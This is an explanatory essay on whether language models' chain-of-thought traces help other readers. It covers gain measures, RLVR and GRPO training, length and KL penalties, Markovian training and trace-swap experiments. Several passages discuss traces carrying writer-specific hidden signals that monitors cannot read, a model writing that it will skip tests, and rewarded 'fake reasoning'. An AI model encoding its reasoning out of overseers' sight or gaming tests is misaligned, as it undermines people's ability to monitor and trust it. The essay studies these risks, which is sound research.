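# Whether a model's chain of thought helps only itself or also other readers

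## What a reasoning trace is and how its usefulness to a reader is measured

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Given a puzzle about how many minutes a walk takes, a model may write down two equations, solve them, check the result, and then give an answer. Models get more hard questions right when they work this way. Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write very long traces.

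Developers mostly reward these models for reaching a correct final answer, and don't check during training whether the reasoning before it would be useful to anyone else. But smaller models learn from traces, monitoring programs search them for signs of trouble, and people read them to see where an answer came from. So it matters whether this training produces reasoning that helps the model that wrote it but fails for models built differently, weaker models and people. Here, the writer is the model that produces a trace, and a reader is a model or person that uses a trace it did not write. A trace transfers when it helps a reader reach the right answer.

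### How a model writes a trace and answers from it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, write this in two lines. For a question x, the trace tokens c_1, c_2 and so on come one at a time, and the answer y comes last:

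c_t ~ LM(· | c_<t, x)

y ~ LM(· | c, x)

The bar means "given". Each trace token depends on the question and all earlier trace tokens, and the answer depends on the question and the whole trace. So a mistake in the third line of working is part of the input for everything after it.

Reasoning models put the trace between two special markers and the answer after the closing one, a layout that *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes formally. This layout makes it easy to test whether a trace transfers to another model. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) paste one model's trace between another model's markers and let the second model answer. The second model receives only the text and computes its own internal state from it, so the same trace can affect the two models differently.

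Bachmann and colleagues give two reasons why a trace helps the model that writes it. More tokens mean more computation before the answer, and the trace lets the model break a problem into smaller ones and keep the intermediate results. If extra computation were the only benefit, any text of the right length would help equally, and a trace would contain little to transfer to another reader. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a post about Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes training a base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering mathematics questions. It did poorly, as did a version trained with an empty trace. This suggests that the content of the tokens matters, though the experiment covered only one model family and one kind of task. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a fuller test that would compare a direct answer with answers given after the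 model's own trace, a correct trace from another source, a slightly corrupted trace, and an irrelevant trace of the same length.

### Some training terms

A base model has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue that training on chosen examples, raising the probability of each token in them. This is called distillation when another model, the teacher, wrote the examples. The model being trained, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's text, often including its traces.

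In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts instead of imitating examples. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the model's code. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers rewarded correct answers and the right output format, but did not directly score the trace's content. Kimi K1.5's developers likewise judged traces largely by whether they led to a correct answer.

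Many recipes add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The model then maximizes

reward − β × KL(current model, reference model)

where the reference is an earlier version of the same model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Text that the earlier version would have found very unlikely costs the current one something. Some developers leave the penalty out. How these forces act on the wording of a trace is the subject of the next section.

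### The gain a trace gives a reader

Take a question x with correct answer a, a trace z, and a reader r. The gain is

P_r(a | x, z) − P_r(a | x)

that is, the reader's probability of answering correctly with the trace, minus the same probability without it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, state the same subtraction for explanations in general. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a model that writes long answers, so researchers let the model answer many times and count. Bachmann and colleagues found 128 runs per point in a trace very reliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses 50 per reasoning step, counting how many end in the same final answer.

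To measure how much a trace helps a reader, we have to subtract the score the reader gets with its own reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, solves 63% of a set of knowledge questions and 10% of a set of logic puzzles with its own reasoning. If it scored 70% on both after reading another model's traces, the traces would have added 7 percentage points on the knowledge questions and 60 on the logic puzzles.

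High accuracy alone does not show that a model's trace contributed to its answers. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic word problems, each paired with a trace from a different problem. The models wrote traces about the wrong quantities but still answered 82% of familiar-length problems correctly. They solved nearly all the problems with up to four operations, but at fifteen operations their accuracy was 20%, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. The likeliest explanation is that the models solved the short problems internally and the traces contributed little, though confirming this would require a run without traces.

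A model's performance without a trace is hard to measure because many models write out their reasoning even when they aren't asked to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer. On grade-school mathematics, 43% of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and a judge model found working in 63% of a sample of these long replies. The researchers then forced a direct answer by writing its opening words into the model's reply and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, chain of thought added 2.7 points on competition mathematics over the requested direct answer and 16.0 points over the forced one. Switching from the requested to the forced baseline also changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs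 of models.

Ariel and colleagues studied models using their own traces, but the same problem arises when a different reader uses the trace. If that reader quietly reasons in its baseline, the trace will appear to have hardly helped. The measured gain also depends on what the trace is compared with. Comparing it with an empty trace shows whether the writer's text is better than no reasoning. Comparing it with the reader's own reasoning shows whether the text adds anything the reader could not have produced itself. A trace can pass the first test but fail the second, which is harder.

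### Information that depends on the reader

In Claude Shannon's information theory, a text is informative only to the extent that it reduces uncertainty. The question "What is 17 × 24?" already determines the answer, so by this measure a correct reasoning trace adds zero bits.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, get around this by writing the reader's limits into the definition. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the opponent's plans from them. For anybody else they are close to noise. Formally, let V be the set of prediction methods the reader is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V can reach after seeing X, where the surprise at an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability the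 method gave it. The usable information in X about Y is the drop in surprise:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

with ∅ standing for no information about Y. If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's measure again. If V is smaller, computation can create information. Decrypting a message adds nothing for Shannon and a great deal for a reader who could not have broken the code. A trace does something similar to a question: it carries out part of the work and leaves the results where a limited reader can pick them up. How much usable information it holds then has no single value, since that depends on who is reading.

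The gain formula is closely related to this quantity, but gain can be negative. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, is never negative because the best method in V can always ignore X. An actual model may fail to ignore a bad trace, which can lower its performance below its own baseline. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) defines a version for single examples, the difference between two log-probabilities of the right answer, which can also be negative.

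A large gain can also come from an explanation that only restates the answer. Chen and colleagues give the example "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms. Two earlier measures based on accuracy gave such sentences high scores. The measure Chen and colleagues propose subtracts what a bare restatement provides, so only new content counts. Similarly, *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) suspects a trace of simply encoding the answer if it removes a disproportionate share of a model's uncertainty. A later section covers how often readers copy answers from traces.

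### A worked example

Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 24. It might write a full trace: "24 is 20 + 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the product is 340 + 68." It might instead write a short one: "Split 24, multiply, add." Neither trace states the answer, 408, so a reader can't copy it.

| | No trace | Full trace | Gain | Short trace | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
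| Different reader | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The writer does equally well with both traces because, once it has settled on a method, it can do the two multiplications internally. A reward for the writer's accuracy therefore doesn't favor either trace, and other pressures in training will determine which kind it learns to produce. The other reader cannot do the multiplications internally, so it gains 0.65 from the trace that writes them out and only 0.10 from the one that omits them. On the logarithmic scale of Ethayarajh and colleagues, these gains are about 1.66 and 0.42 bits.

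With the full trace, the writer and the reader both reach 0.95, but the reader gains nearly twice as much because it starts from a lower baseline. Comparing only their final scores would miss this difference.

### Four reasons a trace can fail to transfer

A small gain from the short trace could have ordinary explanations, and an experiment has to rule them out one by one before it can show that the trace is written in the writer's private language.

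A trace may fail to help because the reader doesn't know enough. A model that doesn't understand modular arithmetic will get little from even a well-written proof that relies on it. To check for this, researchers can give the same reader a complete solution from a source they trust. If that doesn't help either, the trace isn't the cause. They can also give the same trace to other readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, ranked 12 writers by how much their traces helped two weak models, then ranked them again using stronger readers on some of the problems. The new rankings correlated with those from one of the weak models at 0.74 to 0.93, so that model's particular gaps in knowledge had not produced the ordering.

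A trace can also leave out steps the reader needs, as happened in the worked example. It is hard to guess which steps those are. Bachmann and colleagues followed a small Qwen2.5 model through the puzzle about the walk. Setting up and solving the equations for the walking speed, the hard part for a person, barely raised the model's chance of finishing correctly. Substituting the speed back in and adding up raised it far more. The control is to restore the missing steps and change nothing else. *Mind the Gap* (2025) does this for training data. Deleting steps from worked solutions cut the accuracy of models trained on them by up to 28%. Filling gaps in an existing dataset raised a small mathematics model's average score by 3.39 points, while adding steps at random places raised it by only 0.64, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit. These models were trained on the solutions, and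 the effect on a model that reads them while answering could be larger or smaller.

A trace may also be complete but written in a style unfamiliar to its reader. Models are sensitive to layout and phrasing, and in the Claude post, merely cutting traces into chunks lowered performance. The remedy is to reword the trace in the reader's usual style without adding steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models learned more from human-written solutions after these were paraphrased to be closer to the model's own way of writing. *TraceForge* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by keeping the teacher's answer fixed and synthesizing a new trace in the style of the student's model family.

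The remaining content is writer-specific, meaning it helps the writer or closely related models but not an equally able reader built differently. The Claude post gives a hypothetical example in which a model uses a bulleted list to record one thing and a numbered list to record another, then acts on the difference later in the trace. Paraphrasing should destroy such a signal. But giving the writer a paraphrase of its own trace is a poor test, because the unfamiliar wording could hurt its performance even if the trace hid nothing. The author instead had another model paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematics traces and trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to write in the paraphrased style. Its accuracy was very close to that of the same base model trained on the originals, so the wording alone carried little of the reasoning in that case. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, though, this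 test cannot detect an idea that only the writer and related models know how to use. Detecting that requires comparing equally able readers from inside and outside the writer's model family.

Only the last explanation, writer-specific content, describes a private shortcut. In the other cases, a reader can learn the subject, or an editor can restore missing steps or change the style, and the trace then works for anyone able enough. A skipped step is work the writer did but left off the page, whereas an able outsider cannot use writer-specific content even when every step is written out. A low gain alone is therefore weak evidence for a private shortcut, and most of the experiments in later sections control for some of the alternatives but not all.

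### Transfer and faithfulness

A trace is faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from transfer, and both Pal and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues distinguish the two. A model could reach 408 by some other internal route and then write out the schoolbook method, and that unfaithful trace would still help a reader a great deal. Conversely, "Split 24, multiply, add" may be an exact account of what the writer did, but the reader in the example got almost nothing from it.

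Another property of a trace is validity, meaning whether the written steps lead to the answer. Validity is easier to test than faithfulness because it does not require looking inside the model. Puduppully and colleagues used a program to check it in their word problems. Even among models trained only on valid traces, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors of grammar or arithmetic but used quantities that the step did not call for. A reader given such a trace might well reach the right number, and its gain would be positive even though the derivation is invalid.

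## How training on a model's own accuracy shapes its reasoning

RLVR scores only the final answer, so no term in its reward depends on another reader of the trace.

### What a trace earns

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, write the reward in a typical form. Given a question x with correct answer a, the model produces a trace z and then an answer y, and it earns

α × 1[y = a] + format reward

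The bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, α is a weight, and the format reward is for laying out the trace and answer properly. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of this sum over the training questions and the model's own attempts at them.

Apart from its layout, the trace doesn't appear in the sum. It matters only because the answer depends on it, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, show exactly how. Suppose only one string counts as the right answer. Fix a trace, and average 1[y = a] over all the answers the model might give after it. The result is

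P_w(a | x, z)

where w is the writer. So a trace is worth the probability that its own writer answers correctly after it. This is the first term of the gain formula from the previous section, with the writer as its own reader.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage (*Staying in the Sweet Spot*, 2025). Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

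In the 17 × 24 example, the writer had a 0.95 chance of success with either the full or the short trace. Suppose a third trace contains an error that reduces the writer's chance to 0.05. The average of the three is 0.65, so their advantages are +0.30, +0.30 and −0.60. (These are averages, since each reward in a real run is 0 or 1.) Training discourages the trace with the error and encourages the other two equally, even though the short one was much less useful to the other reader.

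Zhou and colleagues split the training update into two parts. One part makes a successful trace more likely given the question. The other makes the right answer more likely given the question and that trace, which in effect trains the model to read its own writing. If a model writes something odd and then answers correctly, both the odd text and the step from that text to the right answer become more likely. Other readers don't get this training, so a private convention could form even though no one rewards privacy.

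### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

Since a trace's average reward is P_w(a | x, z), a developer can compute that probability directly instead of sampling an answer and checking it. Zhou and colleagues do this in their VeriFree method. The model writes a trace, a program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the model's own probability for that answer. If only one string counts as correct, the objective is the same as RLVR's, but the training signal has less random noise.

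Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If one token's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01 while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product falls to a fifth of its value, but the average falls only from 0.55 to 0.54. Yu and colleagues then subtract the score the answer gets with no trace and limit the result to between 0 and 1. This is nearly the gain formula, but the subtraction has little effect on which traces training favors. The no-trace score is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, unless the limit has raised some negative results to 0.

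*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards with the logarithm of the same probability, using Llama and Qwen models with about 3 billion parameters. The choice of reward made little difference on short-answer mathematics. Qwen scored 56 or 57% on the MATH benchmark with every reward when it always took its most likely token. On long answers such as proofs, the chance of reproducing the whole reference text is so close to zero that the model learns nothing from the plain probability. It did learn from the logarithm, but the traces almost vanished. Llama's traces on proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, most of them formatting, and the model predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as a version trained without traces.

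Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation for this. At the start of training, shorter traces were associated with higher probabilities for the right answer, which would push the model toward brevity. They also suggest that the model can reason internally while writing a long answer. Whatever the cause, the result fits the formula. This kind of training gives a model no incentive to keep a trace that doesn't improve the model's own score, even if another reader would have found the trace useful.

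Zhou and colleagues point to a different risk in two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO. Both give full weight to training the model to produce the reference answer, however bad the trace before it. Suppose a trace ends "finally resulting in a total of 7 apples" and the right answer is 6. The model still learns to write 6 after that trace, while any outside reader would write 7. VeriFree scales this part of the update by the model's probability of the right answer, so a trace like that contributes little to it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this problem may explain why the older methods did worse, but they don't test that hypothesis. The log-probability reward has the same full-weight term.

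In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) remove the question from the model's input when it answers, so the chain of thought has to contain all the information needed to answer.

| Method | What a trace earns | What the model sees when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 1 if the model's answer is right, otherwise 0 | Question and trace |
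| VeriFree | The model's probability of the right answer | Question and trace |
| RLPR | The average probability of the answer's tokens, minus the same without a trace | Question and trace |
| Log-probability | The logarithm of the model's probability of the right answer | Question and trace |
| Markovian training | The same logarithm, minus an untrained copy's score with its own trace | Trace only |

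In every row, the model that answers is the model that wrote the trace.

### What could make traces less useful to others

Training on accuracy alone doesn't reward a model for writing out a step it can do internally. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses automatically generated puzzles from ReasoningGym to measure whether a model uses its own trace and, separately, whether an outside verifier can recover the answer from it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) guaranteed neither. The proposed explanation is that the models can solve many of the puzzles without any trace, so their accuracy can rise without improvement on either measure.

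Still, plain RLVR doesn't penalize a model for writing out a step, whereas a length penalty does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes several kinds of length penalty, all of which reduce the reward for longer responses. In the multiplication example, suppose each token reduces the reward by 0.001, the full trace has 40 tokens and the short one has 8. The full trace then gets a reward of 0.91 and the short one gets 0.942, which breaks the tie in favor of the trace that helped the other reader less.

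Some length penalties adapt to the problem. CL-R1, one method in the survey, sets its length allowance by the longest correct solution in the group, which puts strong pressure on easy problems and leaves more room on hard ones. But a problem that is easy for the model writing the solution may be hard for a weaker reader, and the penalty then removes steps where that reader needs them. Developers still have a reason to use such penalties, because tokens cost money.

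Silent steps and length penalties both leave gaps that an editor could fill, so content specific to the model that wrote the trace would need another source. One candidate is how GRPO assigns credit. Each attempt gets a single advantage, which applies to all its tokens. If a trace ends in the right answer, everything in it becomes more likely, including any wrong lines, asides and strange abbreviations.

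*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) grades the reasoning in attempts that reached the right answer. On problems the model could learn from, reasoning quality improved substantially early in training. On the others, it stayed low, and the model kept earning rewards for what the paper calls "fake reasoning".

Much of this undeserved credit should cancel out over a long run, because training pushes a phrase down as often as up if it appears equally often in right and wrong attempts. Shared credit alone would therefore make a model's style drift at random, without making it private. But training steadily reinforces a quirk that helps the writer, and the part of the update that trains the model on its own traces could turn a harmless quirk into a helpful one. This is a plausible route to writer-specific content, but it is only inferred from the formula. Confirming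 it would require observing a quirk become useful to its writer, and to no one else, during training.

### What keeps traces readable

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues give the main reason to expect a model's useful reasoning to help other readers too. A base model learns from human text, so the traces that help it most are likely to be in human language, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever helps. If a model writes that it will try to skip some tests, skipping them becomes a natural continuation, because human text tends to continue that way. Developers train different model families on much the same kind of text, so words that steer one model should usually steer another. But this argument only covers where training starts, not how far a long run can move the model's reasoning from there.

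The KL penalty limits that movement, but its strength can differ greatly between papers. Suppose training makes a model almost certain to write a token that its earlier version gave a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty for that token is about 6.9 × β, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. Viteri and colleagues set β at 0.1, so the penalty is 0.69. Lee and colleagues set it at 0.001, so the penalty is 0.0069. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalties add up over the trace, the smaller penalty allows more than a hundred such tokens before they outweigh the reward. This comparison is rough, because programs differ in how they scale the reward and whether they add or average over tokens.

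Zhou and colleagues drop the penalty, citing studies that found removing it has no significant impact. The penalty could still matter to other readers even when it doesn't affect the writer's score. However, it discourages only unusual text, so it may not prevent short traces that skip steps, since these may be ordinary text.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on clear, readable solutions before reinforcement learning begins. The model then starts with that style, and if the KL penalty uses the fine-tuned model as its reference, it keeps pulling the model back toward that style. VeriFree skips this stage and starts from base models.

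These protections can lower performance. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the traces from disappearing with a stronger KL penalty, and also with a penalty for every token below a minimum length. Both kept the traces long but reduced performance. They also tried training the model to answer after a trace, before reinforcement learning began. That kept the length stable, but the model only matched the performance of the version trained without traces.

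### Which method of reasoning training selects

Many kinds of trace can earn the same reward, so it matters which of them training finds. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about this for a very small model, a simplified one-layer version of the transformer network that language models use. The model gets the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, plus a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain containing the starting point. If the chain runs 7 → 2 → 9 → 4 and the start is 7, the natural trace is "2, 9, 4".

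The reward depends only on the last point the model names. A model can earn nearly all of it by following the chain link by link, or by wandering along the right chain, mostly backward and occasionally forward, until it happens to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the link-by-link method if enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain. Without those easy examples, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. Their experiments with Qwen models on mathematics problems support the theory.

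This is good news for transfer, because anyone can follow a link-by-link trace. But the task rules out the behavior we are worried about. The model can output only the names of points, so it can't invent a notation. It also can't work silently, because under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the task in one step at every chain length. By contrast, a language model doing school mathematics has a huge vocabulary and can do many of the steps without writing them down. The theorem also compares a direct method with a wasteful one, not a full solution with a shorthand.

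### Taking the question away

Markovian training is the most direct attempt to make a trace carry the reasoning. The model sees the question while it writes the trace. Then a program removes the question, and the model has to predict the answer from the trace alone. Viteri and colleagues define the reward as

ln P_w(a | z) − ln P_0(a | z_0)

where P_0 is a frozen copy of the model from before training and z_0 is the trace that copy wrote for the same question. The question x is missing from both terms. "Markovian" refers to processes in which the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace.

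Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, improved from 19.6% to 57.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with traces of at most 100 tokens. A version that could still see the question reached 63.3%. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the model that couldn't see the question did about as well as the one that could (79.9% against 78.6%). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it did much worse (55.5% against 68.7%).

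One variation of the method removes the term that directly trains the model to predict the answer from its own trace. Without this term, the model scored 62.2% on GSM8K, higher than with the full method, so the improvement on those problems did not depend on explicitly teaching the model to read its own traces. On long additions, removing the term lowered accuracy from 98% to 81%. The GSM8K result counts somewhat against the idea that the model learned a private code, but the test doesn't fully separate writing from reading, since the same weights do both.

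Viteri and colleagues then gave Llama's GSM8K traces to three other models: Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As training went on, the traces raised all three models' probabilities of the right answer, along with Llama's own. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2, an old and much weaker model, couldn't decode a sophisticated hidden message, and they conclude that the traces contain ordinary reasoning in natural language.

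I think most readers' first reaction should be to look at the traces, and they weaken the argument.

In the two question-and-answer samples that Viteri and colleagues print, the trained model's reasoning states the result. Its trace for a long addition problem ends with "The answer is 761", and its trace for a problem about frogs ends with the result that the largest weighs 108 pounds more than the smallest. The matching traces from the untrained model don't reach a result. One contains general advice about adding numbers, and the other sets up an equation and stops.

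GPT-2 can predict 761 without following the fourteen additions when 761 has just appeared in the text. Its rising score shows that the answer isn't hidden in a code GPT-2 can't read, but the score would rise even if the steps before the answer were meaningless to GPT-2. The reward also encourages writing the answer in the reasoning, because once the question is removed, nothing else makes the answer easier to predict.

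Viteri and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that, on a hard problem, the model can't compute the answer while it reads the question, so it has to work the answer out in the trace before stating it. This is a good reason to expect real working in the trace, but it doesn't show that the other models used it. Two samples are also too few to show how often the answer appears. Deleting the stated answers and rescoring the traces would settle much of this, as would giving GPT-2 only the last line.

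The experiment with Wikipedia articles avoids this problem because the model hasn't seen the answer when it writes its trace. It reads 200 tokens of an article, writes a 50-token trace, and then has to predict the next 100 tokens from the trace. As Mistral's traces became more useful to Mistral itself, they also helped Llama more. This is better evidence of shared language, although the traces mostly summarize the article. In the printed example, the trained model restates the opening of an entry on cell death under the label "Compressed text".

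These results lack two comparisons. The transfer test uses only traces from Markovian training, so it can't show whether these traces help other models more than ordinary RLVR traces do. The table comparing training algorithms also doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because every variation changes something else. The penalty is set at 0.1, a hundred times the value Lee and colleagues use. Viteri and colleagues credit it with discouraging hidden codes, but how much of the effect comes from the penalty is unknown.

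### Training two small models with GRPO

Pal and colleagues tested ordinary RLVR more directly. They trained two small models with GRPO on MedCalc-Bench, where each problem gives a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. Another model then removed any explicit statement of the answer from the traces produced before and after training, which prevents the most obvious form of copying. Five other reasoning models read the edited traces. "Agreement" below is how often pairs of readers gave the same answer, right or wrong, after reading the same trace.

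| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| The same model, after | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| The same model, after | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |

Llama's result is the clearest evidence in this section that training on a model's own accuracy can help other readers. After training, the readers scored almost exactly as well with Llama's traces as Llama did. On the same benchmark, they averaged 0.29 with an empty trace and 0.32 with their own reasoning, so Llama's traces helped them more than their own reasoning did.

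The DeepSeek results suggest, but don't establish, that training helped only the writer. The model's own accuracy improved only slightly, and the error ranges touch. After training, it still got 82% of the problems wrong, so most of its traces led to a wrong answer. Readers' accuracy was about 0.30 both before and after training, the same as with an empty trace, so the traces had no net effect on it.

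The trained traces more than tripled agreement by steering the readers toward the same answers, many of which were wrong. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) finds that RLVR narrows a model's solutions to a few rigid patterns, which may explain the increase. A more standard solution could be easier to follow to its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is correct. Pal and colleagues didn't test this link.

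Comparing model families also suggests that the traces don't contain private content. The DeepSeek model and most of the five readers are built on Qwen, so if training had produced content that only related models could use, the DeepSeek traces should have had the advantage. Instead, Llama's traces helped. This isn't a clean test, because the two writers differ so much in accuracy.

### Following transfer through a training run

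Lee and colleagues looked at many points in a single course of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary RLVR for 150 steps on about 3,000 of the harder problems in the MATH training set. At intervals they took the model's traces on 500 test problems, cut each one off after 70% of its tokens, and had the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct finish it. They call the smaller model's accuracy the writer's transferability. (They also trained a model with a reward for this, which a later section covers.)

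Late in the run, transferability under ordinary RLVR clearly dropped, while the writer's own average accuracy held steady. One would expect this if training had started to favor traces that work only for the writer, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the model came to rely on "fragile or idiosyncratic traces".

Another measurement suggests that the reasoning became fragile rather than idiosyncratic. The researchers had the writer attempt each problem 64 times and scored its most common answer. This score also fell late in training. By the end, RLVR had raised the model's average accuracy from 71.0% to 76.2%, but the most common answer was right on 82.2% of problems, slightly below the original model's 82.6%. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt fell from 95.2% to 92.2%. A good private code would help its writer across repeated attempts, but the writer became less dependable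 too. The drop in the most-common-answer score, however, amounts to only two problems out of 500.

The choice of reader further limits the conclusion. The 3B model is less able than the writer and comes from the same family, so testing it can't show whether an equally able model from another family would struggle with the traces. If the 3B model did worse with traces from late in training, those traces may have left out steps it needed. The result could also depend on where the traces were cut. If the writer began to put its decisive step or the answer later in the trace, the first 70% would contain less, even if the complete trace were just as clear.

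### Why the results differ

The experiments started with models at different levels of accuracy. Pal and colleagues' Llama began at 0.12 and had much room to improve. When a model goes from mostly wrong traces to many correct ones, nearly any reader benefits. Lee and colleagues' Qwen model began at 71% and gained about five points. Once the writer's accuracy has leveled off, further training has few errors left to correct, and changes that don't help readers, such as narrowing and drift, can have more effect. On this account, transfer would rise early in a training run and could fall late in the same run. The results are consistent with this account, but no one has yet followed a weak model from its first gains to a long plateau with the same readers throughout.

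The tests also used different readers. Four of the five in Pal and colleagues' test were larger than either writer, while Lee and colleagues' reader had less than half the writer's parameters. A strong reader can fill in a missing step, so a trace that skips steps could score well in Pal and colleagues' test and badly in Lee and colleagues', even if nothing in it is private to the writer. GPT-2 is weaker than Lee and colleagues' reader, yet it benefited from Llama's GSM8K traces, probably because many of them stated the answer.

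To separate these explanations, researchers could save a model at regular points in a long RLVR run and give its traces to two equally able readers, one from the writer's model family and one from outside it. They would test both complete and truncated traces, with stated answers removed, then repeat the test with missing steps restored. If both readers' performance recovered, omissions would explain the late decline in performance. If only the related reader recovered, the result would suggest that the traces contain writer-specific content.

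## Answering from another model's complete reasoning

A more direct way to look for writer-specific content is to swap traces between finished models. If a trace contains much that only its writer can use, the writer should benefit more from it than an equally able model that reads the same text.

### The swap, step by step

Pal and colleagues swapped traces among five reasoning models: Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. At least three of the five descend from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, while GPT-OSS-20B comes from OpenAI. A swap works like this:

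1. The writer reads a problem and writes a trace, always taking its most likely next token.
2. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, deletes the sentences that state the answer and leaves the others exactly as they were.
3. A program puts the remaining text between the reader's own thinking markers, after the same problem.
4. The reader writes its answer, as if it had just finished reasoning.

For comparison, each model also answered from its own trace, after the same deletions, and from an empty one.

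The deletions target conclusions, so intermediate results can remain. For example, a trace about body mass index might lose "So the BMI is 22.9" but keep "70 divided by 3.06", leaving the reader only one division to do.

The models worked on 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, the medical calculation benchmark from the previous section, and on 20 "instruction induction" tasks with five items each. In the induction tasks, a model sees five inputs with their outputs and must write the instruction that links them, such as finding the smallest even number in a list and returning its square root.

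Accuracy is how often a reader's answer matches the correct one. Consistency, the agreement measure from the previous section, is how often two readers of the same trace give the same answer. For tasks whose answers are instructions, the wording rarely matches exactly, so both measures use BERTScore, an automatic rating of how similar two texts are. On those tasks, a consistency of 62% means that the average similarity was 62%, not that 62% of the answers were identical.

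### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Sharing a trace raised consistency on MedCalc-Bench from a baseline of 25% to up to 66%. On instruction induction, traces that combine sentences from several models raised consistency from 54% to 62%. Pal and colleagues repeated the MedCalc-Bench analysis after the benchmark's makers released corrected answers, and found much the same pattern.

Two different models that share a trace can agree more often than one model does across two traces of its own. When the same model solved the MedCalc problems twice, once by picking the most likely token at each step and once by random sampling, its two answers matched in 20% to about 50% of cases, compared with the 66% for two models sharing a trace.

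Many of these shared answers were wrong. Average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench did not exceed 41% in any condition, so two readers could both be right in at most 41% of comparisons. If readers agree in 66% of comparisons, they must share the same wrong answer in at least 25%. High consistency therefore shows that a trace influences its readers, but it doesn't show that the trace helps them.

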